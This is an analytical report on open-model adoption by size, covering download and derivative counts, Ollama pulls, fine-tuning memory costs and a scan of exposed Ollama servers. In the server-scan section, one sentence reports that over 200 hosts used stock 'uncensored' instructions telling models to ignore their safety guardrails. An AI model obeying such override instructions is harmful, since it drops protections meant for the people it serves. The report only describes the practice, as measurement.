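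Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct came out in September 2024, so its download count can be checked against the records of Longpre and colleagues, which count each user at most once a day. They list the ten most downloaded models among those created between August 2024 and August 2025. DeepSeek-R1 is first, with 2.8 per cent of downloads. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct isn't on the list, so it had at most 0.8 per cent, the share of the model in tenth place. Yet Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's raw downloads in its first month were twice DeepSeek-R1's total up to May 2026. Repeated requests from a limited number of machines would explain this well.

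The comparison suggests that raw counts exaggerate the lead of at least some small models several times over, but it doesn't show that large models are the most popular. DeepSeek-R1 was famous, and many people may have tried it once or downloaded it without being able to run it. Downloads of small models are also spread over many repackaged copies. The same top ten includes quantized copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, each with about 1 per cent, and the leading publisher of that year was lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models for personal computers. Longpre and colleagues don't publish the share of each size class for language models alone, which would be the most useful correction.

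### Comparing models of the same age

Lambert and Brand propose a Relative Adoption Metric, which divides a model's downloads by the tenth-highest download count in its size class at the same age. After 90 days, gpt-oss-120b had 10.3 million downloads and the tenth-highest count in the 100–250B class was about 475,000, giving the model a score of 21.7. MiniMax M2.1, a 229B model in the same class, had 372,000 downloads at that age and scored 0.78.

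Lambert's earlier version of the metric, from January 2026, divided by the median of the top ten instead of the tenth-highest figure. Lambert and Brand chose both measures over the mean because of outliers like Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They have also updated the models used for comparison. Between the two versions, gpt-oss-120b's 90-day score fell from 40 to 21.7, although its downloads hardly changed, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, still uses the metric and gives GLM-5.3, released in September 2026, a seven-day score of 3.39.

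RAM scores can't show which sizes are most popular, but the cutoffs can. Lambert and Brand state them for the 1–5B class up to 60 days. Dividing a model's downloads by its score gives the others:

| Days after release | 1–5B | 100–250B | 250B and above | 1–5B ÷ 250B and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24,000 | 22,000 | 61,000 | 0.4 |
| 14 | 84,000 | 77,000 | 112,000 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 500,000 | 207,000 | 218,000 | 2.3 |
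| 60 | 1.5M | 475,000 | 730,000 | 2.1 |
| 90 | 3.4M | 475,000 | 1.09M | 3.1 |
| 180 | 9.3M | 1.06M | 1.09M | 8.5 |

In the first two weeks, the tenth-ranked giant model has more downloads than the tenth-ranked small one, but after six months the small model has more than eight times as many. Much of small models' lead in all-time downloads therefore comes from how long people and programs keep requesting them.

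This pattern would be expected if products and test pipelines keep requesting small models while companies download a flagship once and store it. The difference may also reflect when the models were released. Many of the leading small models date from 2024, when the hub had less traffic, while most of the leading large models are from 2025 or 2026. This would inflate the large models' early downloads relative to those of the small models. Also, when the figure for a later cutoff is lower than the figure for an earlier one, Lambert and Brand use the earlier figure for both. This may be why the 250B class doesn't grow after 90 days, and it could make the final gap look smaller than it is.

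### Four times or fifty times

Estimates of the download gap between small and large models differ by more than a factor of ten. Lambert wrote in January 2026 that the median top-ten model of 1–9B parameters has only about four times as many downloads as the median top-ten model above 100B. Hugging Face repeated the figure in its spring review as the gap that remains after allowing for the larger number of small models. Lambert and Brand estimate that a 1.5B model gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as a 400B one.

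The two estimates describe different things, and the models' ages probably explain much of the remaining difference. Lambert doesn't state how old the models in the four-times comparison are, but the scores on the same page imply that after 30 days the median leading model had about 570,000 downloads in the 1–5B class and 650,000 in the 7–9B class, against 150,000 for 100–250B and 210,000 for the largest. The medians for the two smaller classes are about 2.7 to 4.4 times those for the two larger ones, so a ratio of about four is plausible for models in their first weeks.

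By May 2026 the gap in all-time downloads was wider. The top ten models in each of the two size groups between 1B and 9B had a combined median of 55.6 million downloads, about 11 times the combined median of 5.1 million for the top tens in the two groups above 100B.

The range of 10 to 50 looks like a rule of thumb for individual models, not a calculated result. Lambert and Brand present it as intuitively obvious and don't show how they arrived at it. It fits some pairs of models in their lists but not others. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct has 45 times as many downloads as Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, but only 8.5 times as many as Llama-3.1-405B. The upper end of the range deserves little trust because Qwen2.5-1.5B has the most suspicious download history.

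A size class's share of all downloads also depends on how many models it contains, so neither ratio measures that share. Lambert found that models of 1–9B had more than 1.4 billion of about 2 billion downloads, or about 70 per cent. He attributes this partly to the far larger number of models released at those sizes. If a typical popular small model has four times the downloads of a typical popular large one, and there are five times as many small models, the small class will have twenty times the downloads. Total downloads are the right measure of how many copies are in circulation, subject to the problems with the counter. Downloads of a typical model are more relevant to a developer deciding which size to publish.

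### Which developers' downloads come from large models

The sizes of model downloaded vary widely by developer. According to Hugging Face's summer report, models above 70B made up nearly all of MiniMax's downloads in 2026, 88 per cent of Moonshot's, 55 per cent of DeepSeek's and almost none of Google's. This largely reflects what each company offers. Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai publish almost nothing below 70B, as The AI Wire notes, while Alibaba and Tencent publish models across the whole range of sizes. The three Google models in Lambert and Brand's top tens are all 12B or smaller.

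Developers used to release small models first and larger ones later. According to 华尔街见闻, Hugging Face says this changed because quantization tools now bring large models to local devices much faster, so labs have less need to start with a small one.

Alibaba is the clearest example of a company whose downloads come mostly from small models. Its Qwen models have about 1.32 billion downloads in the seven top tens, with 88 per cent going to models under 10B and 1.5 per cent to models above 100B. Across all the models that Lambert and Brand track, Qwen has 44 per cent of downloads below 10B, while DeepSeek has 47 per cent at 250B and above. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* attributes DeepSeek's lead mainly to four models, two versions each of V3 and R1. Using the dashboard that accompanies *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted more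 than 750 million downloads of Qwen2.5 models of up to 7B in 2025. They left out downloads more than a year after a model's release, so old software can't be the main cause of that total, though tests that load new models could be.

A ranking of developers by total downloads is therefore partly a ranking by model size. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B had 32.9 million downloads, including their quantized versions, while OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax had 32.8 million combined. Interconnects describes the adoption of newer laboratories as close to a rounding error, which is fair for the totals. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which few people could run at home, had 10.4 million downloads in its first 90 days, nearly ten times the cutoff for its class.

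Because of these differences, a rule that required testing only for models above 70B parameters would cover nearly all downloads of MiniMax's models, about half of DeepSeek's, and almost none of Google's.

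## Fine-tunes and adapters by size of base model

A derivative is usually better evidence of use than a download, because somebody had to make it and upload it. Derivative counts suggest that people who fine-tune language models usually start with small ones. This evidence is indirect, because the published totals are grouped by developer and model family, not by size. The totals also exclude private derivatives.

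### How the hub traces a derivative

People who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can name its base model in the model card. The hub stores the name as a tag, `base_model:ORG/MODEL`, and a longer form of the tag gives the type of derivative. For example, a tag that begins with `base_model:finetune:` links a fine-tune to its parent. The hub counts the tags to show how many fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantizations a model has. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to map 1.86 million models.

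Fine-tunes and adapters are the best evidence that people modify a model, because both change what it does, while a quantization shows only that someone wanted to run it. A merge has several parents, so it may appear in several counts.

The hub's labels can be wrong. DJ-Research's *Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct* is an unmodified copy of Meta's model, yet the hub lists it as a fine-tune, apparently one of 1,076. basecompute's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* is also listed as a fine-tune, although it contains only 4-bit and 8-bit builds for Apple computers. Perhaps the uploaders named a base model without saying how theirs was related to it, and the hub assumed the most common relationship.

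Many models have no base-model tag. librarian-bots' *Base model explorer* found base-model information for 337,000 of about 887,000 models, or 38 per cent, when the hub was less than half its August 2025 size. Some of the rest were original models with no parent. But a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues collected had no model card, where an uploader would normally name the parent. Longpre and colleagues found that the hub's records often miss derivations, so their annotators added them by hand for the labelled sample.

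### Six totals for one family

The published totals for Qwen in 2026 range from 113,000 derivatives to more than 300,000:

| Date | Derivatives | Who counted, and what |
|---|---|---|
| March | Over 113,000 | Hugging Face, the Qwen family |
| March | Over 200,000 | Hugging Face, every model that tags Qwen |
| About May | 134,553 | *hf derivatives monthly* |
| August | 151,448 | Hugging Face, Qwen-based models |
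| August | Over 300,000 | Alibaba |
| November | Over 170,000 | Hugging Face, models built on Qwen |

Hugging Face published both March figures in its spring review. Constellation Research quotes the August figure and a growth rate of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day from Hugging Face's summer report. 凤凰网 gives the November figure. *hf derivatives monthly*, a table on the hub, is undated, but its total is consistent with a date around May at that growth rate.

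Hugging Face's narrower counts are consistent with each other. Four months at 180 to 210 a day would add 22,000 to 26,000 to the August total, bringing it to 173,000 to 177,000 by the end of November. The March figure probably uses data from around January, if we work backwards from these counts.

Alibaba's total is twice Hugging Face's from the same week. Fortune (2026) took it from a company statement and doesn't explain the method. In March, counting every model that tags Qwen gave a total about 1.8 times the narrower count. The same ratio in August would give 268,000, so Alibaba may use a similarly broad rule and perhaps also count models from its own hub, ModelScope.

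Lambert and Brand use much stricter rules. They count a derivative only if it has more than five lifetime downloads and its base is one of the language models they track. They also exclude copies in GGUF and in MLX, a format for Apple computers, because these are especially common for small, popular models. Under these rules, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44 per cent to 11 per cent. In *hf derivatives monthly*, which includes older derivatives and models for images and speech, Qwen has only 32 per cent of the total for the top twenty organisations.

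None of these rules accounts for how much people use a derivative, beyond a minimum number of downloads. According to 华尔街见闻, 85.6 per cent of all models on the hub have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. For some analyses, Longpre and colleagues credit a derivative's downloads to its base model, so a popular fine-tune counts for more than a rarely downloaded one. Breaking down those credited downloads by base model size would give a better measure than any of the six totals.

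### Children and grandchildren

Counts also depend on whether they include derivatives of derivatives. Laufer and colleagues drew the family tree of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. It has 146 derivatives over five generations, but only 18 are direct children, five of them fine-tunes and 13 quantizations. The other 128 descend from just two of the fine-tunes, so a count of direct children would miss 88 per cent of the derivatives. The *Hugging Face Model Derivatives Explorer*, by littlebird13, counts both direct and indirect children by following tags for up to ten rounds.

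The hub counts fine-tunes and adapters of a re-uploaded base model separately from those of the original. Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, re-uploaded Meta's 8B model as *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct*. The hub listed this copy among 569 fine-tunes, apparently of the original, when the copy already had 182 fine-tunes and 36 adapters of its own. Including the copy's fine-tunes would have raised the original's fine-tune count by about a third.

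This problem probably affects small models more. Unsloth's page advertises free notebooks for fine-tuning several models of 7B to 9B with 58 to 62 per cent less memory than usual, so its copies attract people with little hardware. Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives, behind Alibaba and Google. Yet Unsloth doesn't appear in *hf derivatives monthly*, which lists organisations with as few as 3,010 derivatives. The table's compilers may have credited Unsloth's derivatives to the original developers or left them out.

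Models in these trees don't reliably keep their parent's licence either. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives tend to move from restrictive or commercial licences to permissive ones, sometimes in breach of the parent's terms. A developer who restricts a flagship model's licence therefore can't assume that every derivative will carry the restriction.

### A few dozen models have most of the fine-tunes

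Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) found in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* that 52 of 4,121 base models, or 1.26 per cent, accounted for 80 per cent of fine-tunes. They identified fine-tunes from tags and names, and acknowledge that they may have missed some because of inconsistent labelling. They also excluded GPT-2 and the BERT models because Hugging Face's creation dates for them are wrong. In the ranking in librarian-bots' explorer, which doesn't exclude these models, ten base models account for nearly half of all tagged derivatives.

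Because fine-tunes are so concentrated, their typical size depends on the sizes of a few dozen popular base models. Bhandari and colleagues don't break down the 52 by size. The models they single out for rapid growth include Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, at 3.8B parameters, and OpenAI's speech recogniser whisper-large-v3, at about 1.5B, but two examples are too few to show a pattern.

Their main aim was to predict how many fine-tunes a model will eventually have. They adapted a formula for citations of scientific papers:

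fine-tunes after t months = e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) ÷ σ)) − 1

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. μ sets how soon the fine-tunes arrive, σ sets how long they keep coming, and λ sets how many there will be in total. As t grows, Φ approaches 1, so the total approaches e^λ − 1. This is about two fine-tunes when λ is 1 and about 22,000 when λ is 10.

The formula fits most models' histories reasonably well, but its forecasts are unreliable. For a minority of models, the fitted λ was as high as 10 million, which is meaningless as a forecast. The researchers also applied the method to downloads, using DeepSeek-R1's first 20 days to predict 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. By May 2026, 16 months after its release, the model had 24.8 million. This failure doesn't undermine the finding about concentration, which doesn't depend on the formula.

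### What the developer totals imply about size

*hf derivatives monthly* separates the types of derivative for each organisation. A few of its rows give some idea of how derivatives vary with size:

| Developer | Base models | Fine-tunes | Adapters | Quantizations | All derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 271 | 28,908 | 94,320 | 9,564 | 134,553 |
| Meta | 72 | 21,056 | 13,225 | 3,597 | 38,818 |
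| Black Forest Labs | 17 | 812 | 37,779 | 211 | 38,823 |
| DeepSeek | 68 | 3,131 | 2,100 | 1,748 | 7,439 |
| TinyLlama | 18 | 782 | 2,193 | 281 | 3,315 |
| Gensyn | 5 | 3,176 | 1 | 6 | 3,183 |

The table shows no merges for any organisation, which can't be right, since Unsloth's copy of one Llama model had 13. The merges may be counted in a separate "other" column.

DeepSeek is the best available test of whether people modify very large models, because it accounts for nearly half of all downloads of language models with 250B or more parameters. But it has only a twentieth as many derivatives as Qwen. DeepSeek's 68 base models have 3,131 fine-tunes in total, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct alone has 2,831. DeepSeek-R1 probably accounts for much less than that total, because DeepSeek also publishes small models trained on R1's answers, and these are far easier to fine-tune.

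Quantizations make up a larger share of DeepSeek's derivatives (23 per cent) than of Qwen's (7 per cent) or those of TinyLlama, a family of 1.1B models (8 per cent). This may be because people often need to shrink a very large model before they can do anything else with it.

Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai publish almost nothing below 70B, and none of them is in the top twenty. If the table covers them, each has fewer derivatives than TinyLlama, which released its model in 2023 and never had a flagship. This may mean that small models attract more derivatives, but the table omits Unsloth and may leave out other organisations too. Newer models have also had less time to collect derivatives. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest family trees grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

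Most American open models above 100B parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻, citing Hugging Face's summer report. Some were fine-tunes, but the category also includes quantizations, format conversions and versions for particular chips. The chip company AMD uploaded many conversions of very large models in that period but no original model of that size. Companies with plenty of hardware seem to do much of this work, and a good part of it does not change the model's behaviour.

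Image generators are an exception to the pattern. Laufer and colleagues found that FLUX.1-dev, a 12B image generator from Black Forest Labs, had more direct children than any other model on the hub. Adapters make up 97 per cent of the derivatives of the company's models (see table). Many of these adapters teach the model an artistic style or the appearance of a character, which takes only a small set of pictures. A model of 10B or more can therefore attract tens of thousands of modifications if adapters for it are easy to make and people enjoy making them.

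### Counts for individual models

The hub's own counts for individual models give more detail, but only for small models. They appear on the pages of derivatives such as Mozilla's *Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct*, alamios's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-GGUF-f16*, rombodawg's *Rombos-LLM-V2.5-Qwen-7b* and githubear's *Qwen-2.5-7B-BLOCK-FT*, and on those of the DJ-Research and basecompute copies. Some of these pages don't give the parent's full name, so the match to a base model is an inference.

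| Base model | Type | Count | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Quantizations | 75 | January 2025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Quantizations | 372 | March 2025 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tunes | 1,073 | April 2025 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Fine-tunes | 2,625 | June 2026 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Fine-tunes | 2,831 | July 2026 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Fine-tunes | 1,076 | August 2026 |

Two rival models in the sample, of about the same size and age, have almost the same number of fine-tunes. The sample contains no model above 8B, so it can't show how fine-tuning falls off with size. It also can't show whether people fine-tune 0.5B models more than 7B ones, because the only count for a 0.5B model is of quantizations and is nearly two years old.

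Those two models also have similar ratios of fine-tunes to downloads, at about one public fine-tune for every 50,000 downloads. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had 152.4 million downloads by May 2026, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 133.8 million. Many of those downloads are repeats, and many fine-tunes are private, but publishing a modified model is clearly rare compared with downloading one. Many published fine-tunes also get little use. githubear's, for instance, has an empty description and had four downloads in a month.

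### Automated uploads

Automated uploads of derivatives, like automated downloads, inflate the counts for the smallest sizes. Gensyn, a company that builds systems for training AI across many people's computers, runs a project called RL Swarm. Each participant's computer trains its own copy of a small model by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and a program scores its answers. The software can then upload the trained copy to Hugging Face under a generated name.

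Featherless AI's *Model Releases* (2026), a catalogue from a company that hosts open models, includes several of these uploads. One is named Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct-Gensyn-Swarm-flexible_fierce_owl. Two others, built on the 0.5B coding version of Qwen2.5, have names ending in "hibernating_agile_marmot" and "hulking_opaque_wallaby". None of the three has any likes, but they appear to have 2,560, 281 and 479 downloads, respectively. All three would pass the five-download filter that Lambert and Brand use. By these raw counts they would also pass the 200-download cutoff in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, although its daily limit per user might remove some of them.

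In *hf derivatives monthly*, Gensyn's five base models have 3,176 fine-tunes and one adapter. If all the fine-tunes counted towards Qwen, they would raise its total of 28,908 by 11 per cent, which would hardly change a comparison between developers. But if most of them started from a single 0.5B model, that model would have about as many fine-tunes as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the most popular models on the hub. The true number of swarm uploads may be higher, because any that list Alibaba's original model as their parent are counted under Qwen.

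Other automated uploads are harder to identify. Lambert and Brand attribute a jump in Qwen's derivatives in June 2024 mostly to spam that got through their filter. 凤凰网 reports that by September 2026, software identifying itself as an AI agent was creating about one in seven new repositories on the hub. Those repositories include datasets and apps as well as models, and many agents were presumably following a person's instructions. Even so, an upload is becoming weaker evidence that a person chose a particular base model.

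### Why small models are cheaper to fine-tune

Full fine-tuning in a common set-up takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, eight times the 2 bytes needed to run the model at 16 bits. The weights take 2 of the 16 bytes, and the gradients, which record how each parameter should change, take another 2. The training software also keeps a more precise copy of the weights (4 bytes) and two running averages of past gradients (8 bytes). The University of Virginia's rule of thumb, four times the size of the model, gives half as much because it amounts to 8 bytes per parameter. The table uses the higher figure and counts GPUs with 80 GB each:

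| Model | Full fine-tuning | GPUs | 4-bit base for an adapter | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8 GB | 1 | 0.25 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 GB | 2 | 4 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,120 GB | 14 | 35 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,480 GB | 81 | 203 GB | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10,736 GB | 135 | 336 GB | 5 |

These are minimums, as they are for running a model. A student could afford to rent two GPUs, but 81 would fill more than ten servers.

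Adapters need much less memory because they train so few values. The weights of one layer form a matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and k columns:

new weights = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

The rank r is small, and α sets how strongly the adapter acts. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million values. An adapter of rank 16 trains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096), or 131,072, less than 1 per cent as many. If an adapter for an 8B model has 40 million values, training it takes 0.64 GB of memory on top of the 4 GB for the base model. The adapter file is about 80 MB at 16 bits, while a full fine-tune of the same model is 16 GB.

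sinhal's *qwen2-5-0-5b-instruct-alpaca* shows how little this can require. It is a rank-16 adapter for a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, trained on 300 examples in one session on a free 16 GB GPU. By the table, full fine-tuning of so small a model might have fit on the same GPU, so people also choose adapters for reasons other than memory, such as speed and file size.

Memory requirements explain why full fine-tunes of flagships are rare, but they explain the shortage of adapters less well. A 70B model at 4 bits fits on one data-centre GPU, and even the 405B needs only three. Another reason is that many people don't need a larger model. Hugging Face argues in its spring review that fine-tuning for a specific task often closes much of the gap between small models and the frontier. Someone who wants to sort customer complaints can fine-tune a 4B model and run it cheaply for years.

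Fine-tuning services remove most of the hardware barrier by letting customers train on rented hardware. One is Thinking Machines' Tinker, which Hugging Face notes was built entirely on open-weight models. Its customers don't have to publish their fine-tuned models, so public counts may miss a good deal of fine-tuning of large models. Public counts also miss the small models that companies fine-tune privately for their own products. Records of the model sizes that customers of fine-tuning services choose would show which omission is larger.

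## Local inference tools and repackaged models

People who run a language model at home have usually downloaded a compressed copy that someone other than the developer made. Evidence from these repackaged files, the tools that fetch them, and scans of computers that have them installed suggests that most people run models with 1B to 14B parameters, although models of around 30B are gaining quickly.

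### From the developer's files to a laptop

The first Llama models needed Nvidia hardware when Meta released them in early 2023. That March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, whose stated goal was to run a model at 4 bits on a MacBook. In *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, Willison (2026) recalls running the 7B Llama on a laptop one night and the 13B the next morning. Gerganov's company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face in February 2026.

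Before an open model runs on a personal computer, someone has usually converted the developer's 16-bit weights to GGUF, quantized them and uploaded the result, often in several versions with different numbers of bits. A program such as Ollama or LM Studio then downloads one version and runs it. Apple computers can also use MLX files. Ollama has a library of ready-made models, and Qwen's guide to Ollama explains how to load GGUF files from elsewhere.

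The most common version is Q4_K_M, which stores most parameters at about 4 bits and some at higher precision. Ollama's *qwen3.6:latest* page lists a 36B model in this format at 24 GB. That is 5.3 bits per parameter, so "4-bit" files can be about a third larger than the simple memory formula predicts.

### Who makes the copies

Model developers do very little of the repackaging themselves. Of 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models on Hugging Face, Qwen published 54, according to The AI Wire. Most developers' download figures therefore leave out many people who run their models at home.

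Longpre and colleagues found that three repackagers, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, had over 22 per cent of recent downloads. Comfy repackages image and video generators, so its share isn't evidence about language models. The largest of the three, lmstudio-community, had 16.4 per cent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, more than DeepSeek and Qwen combined (14.2 per cent). Quantized models of all kinds rose from 1.1 per cent of downloads in 2023 to 3.8 per cent in 2024 and 12.2 per cent in 2025.

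A repackaged copy of a model can have a higher download count than the original. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists 1.14 million downloads in a month for Ornith-1.0-35B, a coding model, and another 1.79 million for its GGUF repository. The hub counts each GGUF file separately, so the copy may not have had more users.

theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026) advises companies to test quantized versions independently, because their behaviour, performance and security may differ from the original's. The same applies to safety testing. When a developer tests only its own 16-bit weights, many people at home are running a file that it never tested.

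### What an Ollama pull records

Ollama's library shows a number of "pulls" for each model. The command `ollama pull` downloads a model, and `ollama run` downloads it if the computer doesn't already have it. Running a stored model shouldn't add to the count, so one pull could lead to a single experiment or a year of daily use. It is unclear from the library how repeated or unfinished downloads are counted.

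Ollama's pull count covers a whole model family. In June 2026, the page for *llama3.1:8b-text-q6_K*, an obscure 6-bit version of the 8B model, showed 116.5 million pulls, the total for Llama 3.1 at every size from 8B to 405B.

The table gives pulls for several leading model families. The May figures come from Ollama's library. The October figures come from *Best Ollama Models (2026)*, a guide by the AI company Morph, which checked them on 16 October.

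| Family | Sizes offered | Default size | Pulls, May 2026 | Pulls, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | 8B | 114.1M | 120.3M |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5B to 671B | 7B in Ollama's README | 85.0M | 93.8M |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B, 3B | 3B | 68.5M | 85.6M |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 4B | 36.5M | 41.2M |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 235B | 8B | 28.5M | 40.3M |
| gpt-oss | 20B, 120B | 20B | 9.5M | 13.9M |
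| Qwen3.6 | 27B, 35B | 35B | 1.0M | 7.1M |

The embedding model nomic-embed-text had 90.5 million pulls in October and would rank third. Totals for the whole library therefore mix different kinds of model, as they do on Hugging Face.

The default size matters because many people probably never choose one. An Ollama model name can end in a tag that specifies a size or quantization, such as `gemma3:27b`. Without a tag, Ollama fetches the version tagged "latest", according to Mintlify's documentation. Ollama's README shows that `ollama run gemma3` fetches the 4B model and `ollama run deepseek-r1` a 7B one. Anyone who copies these commands from a tutorial gets a small model, even if their computer could run a larger one.

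Defaults aren't always small. Ollama made the 35B model the default for Qwen3.6, at 24 GB, and kept it when the 27B arrived a few days later at 17 GB. People who run the command without specifying a size on a 16 GB laptop will download a model that doesn't fit in the laptop's memory.

DeepSeek-R1's 93.8 million pulls are particularly easy to misread because they combine seven sizes, and only the 671B, a 404 GB file, is the model that made DeepSeek famous. The other six are Qwen and Llama models of 1.5B to 70B that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. Most people who say they run DeepSeek at home are probably using one of these six.

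#### Families that reveal the size

Some families offer only small or only large models, so their pulls show which sizes people download. Among text-generating families with at least a million pulls in May 2026, those with only models under 10B had about 148 million pulls in total, about 13 times the 11.7 million for those with nothing below 70B (Llama 3.3, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Mistral Large). This comparison leaves out mixed families such as Llama 3.1.

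The real gap is probably wider, because some of the large models' pull counts are hard to believe. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same number of parameters as R1, had 3.8 million pulls. If every pull had been a complete 404 GB download, the total would have been 1.5 billion GB. That is nearly three times the traffic Llama 3.1 would have generated if everyone who pulled it took the 8B version, which is about 5 GB. Perhaps many people started the download by mistake and stopped it, or the counter records a pull before the large files arrive.

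Home users appear to be moving towards larger models. Qwen3.6, which has no version smaller than 27B, gained 6.1 million pulls between May and October, about as many as Llama 3.1. Its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, gained 4.1 million in its first two months.

Llama 3.2, which comes only in 1B and 3B sizes, gained 17.1 million pulls, more than any of them. Ollama's library showed 18.8 million pulls for it in June 2025, and the total more than quadrupled in the following 16 months. This growth is odd for a 2024 model with many better rivals. Old tutorials and automated tests could explain some of it, as they do for small models on Hugging Face.

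### What exposed servers have installed

Unlike download counts, a scan can show which models are on a computer. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a study with the internet-scanning company Censys published in January 2026, looked for Ollama servers exposed this way over 293 days. It found 175,108 in 130 countries and recorded 7.23 million observations.

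Models of 8–14B were the most common, on 26 per cent of hosts, and the 1–3B and 4–7B bands were almost as common. A host often has two or three models, so the bands may overlap and their percentages shouldn't be added. The 8–14B band combines 8B models, which this report defines as small, with 14B ones. Small models probably account for much of that band, since 8B is the default size for Llama 3.1 and Llama was the most common family.

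The 4-bit format Q4_K_M was on 48 per cent of hosts. Of the quantizations the scan recorded, 72 per cent were 4-bit and 19 per cent were 16-bit. SentinelOne attributes this to limited hardware, which is surely part of the reason. But Q4_K_M also ranked first on the large cloud companies' networks, where customers can rent as much memory as they need. Ollama often supplies Q4_K_M by default, so the same pattern could appear even if few people were short of memory.

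The leading families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, in that order, whether the researchers counted hosts, observations or days online. DeepSeek isn't among them, although DeepSeek-R1 has the second-most pulls. This may be because the scan classified models by their underlying design, which would count DeepSeek's smaller models as Qwen or Llama.

#### How these servers differ from ordinary users

The scan covers a small and unusual group of users. Even if every host had pulled Llama 3.1 once, they would account for less than 0.2 per cent of its pulls. A scan normally misses phones and any laptop behind a home router. The owner of an exposed server has either opened it deliberately, perhaps to use it remotely, or misconfigured it.

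Many of the servers aren't in homes. By one classification, 56 per cent were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband. By another, 32 per cent were on telecom or residential networks and 32 per cent were on the large cloud companies' networks. Servers on home and telecom networks tended to store more models but were less likely to be running one. A list of installed models therefore includes some that people tried once and no longer use.

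Always-on machines also account for most of the observations. The 13 per cent of hosts that appeared more than 100 times produced nearly 76 per cent of observations, while the 36 per cent that appeared only once produced less than 1 per cent. The share of hosts is therefore better than the share of observations for estimating how many people have a model of a given size, and SentinelOne uses the share of hosts for its size bands.

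Small models on these servers can also run code or use other software through tool calling, which about 48 per cent of hosts advertised. A core group of 5,000 hosts was online 87 per cent of the time on average. At least 201 hosts used standard "uncensored" instructions that tell a model to ignore its safety guardrails. Strangers can often use an exposed server without a password while the owner pays for the electricity.

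The scan data end in December 2025, before Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 were released, so they can't show whether the move towards 30B models that the pulls suggest is real. Repeating the scan would be the best way to check.

### Very large models on local hardware

Repositories that declare the GGUF format grew by 464 per cent in the first seven months of 2026, while those for Hugging Face's Transformers library grew by 16 per cent. One person with a script can convert every new release at every size, and some of the growth may come from uploaders who began to label their files properly, so the increase does not show that people are running larger models.

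GGUF versions now exist for models of up to about 2.8 trillion parameters. Very few home users can run trillion-parameter models, although The AI Wire reports that such models "reach users through llama.cpp". CloudRift's *The State of Open Coding AI Models in July 2026* (2026) puts the published files of Kimi K3, a 2.8T model, at 1.56 TB, which is already only 4.5 bits per parameter. Even at 1.125 bits, the lowest in the table below, the weights would take up 394 GB, more than three workstations with 128 GB each could hold.

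According to CloudRift, members of the forum r/LocalLLaMA use the largest open models through paid online services, even though they are keener than most people to run models at home. CloudRift, which sells computing services and so has an interest in the claim, concludes that nobody hosts a model of that size for themselves. Its account of the forum supports this for individuals, but companies with enough GPUs can host such models.

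#### Does parameter count still predict who can run a model?

For most of the files people download, it does. But extreme quantization has weakened the link, as these files from CloudRift, Morph and Hugging Face show:

| Model | Parameters | File size | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonsai-27B (1-bit) | 27B | 3.9 GB | 1.2 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 8B | 5.3 GB | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | 18 GB | 5.3 |
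| Nemotron-3.5-bolt | 74B | 25 GB | 2.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B | 65 GB | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125B | 105 GB | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800B | 1,560 GB | 4.5 |

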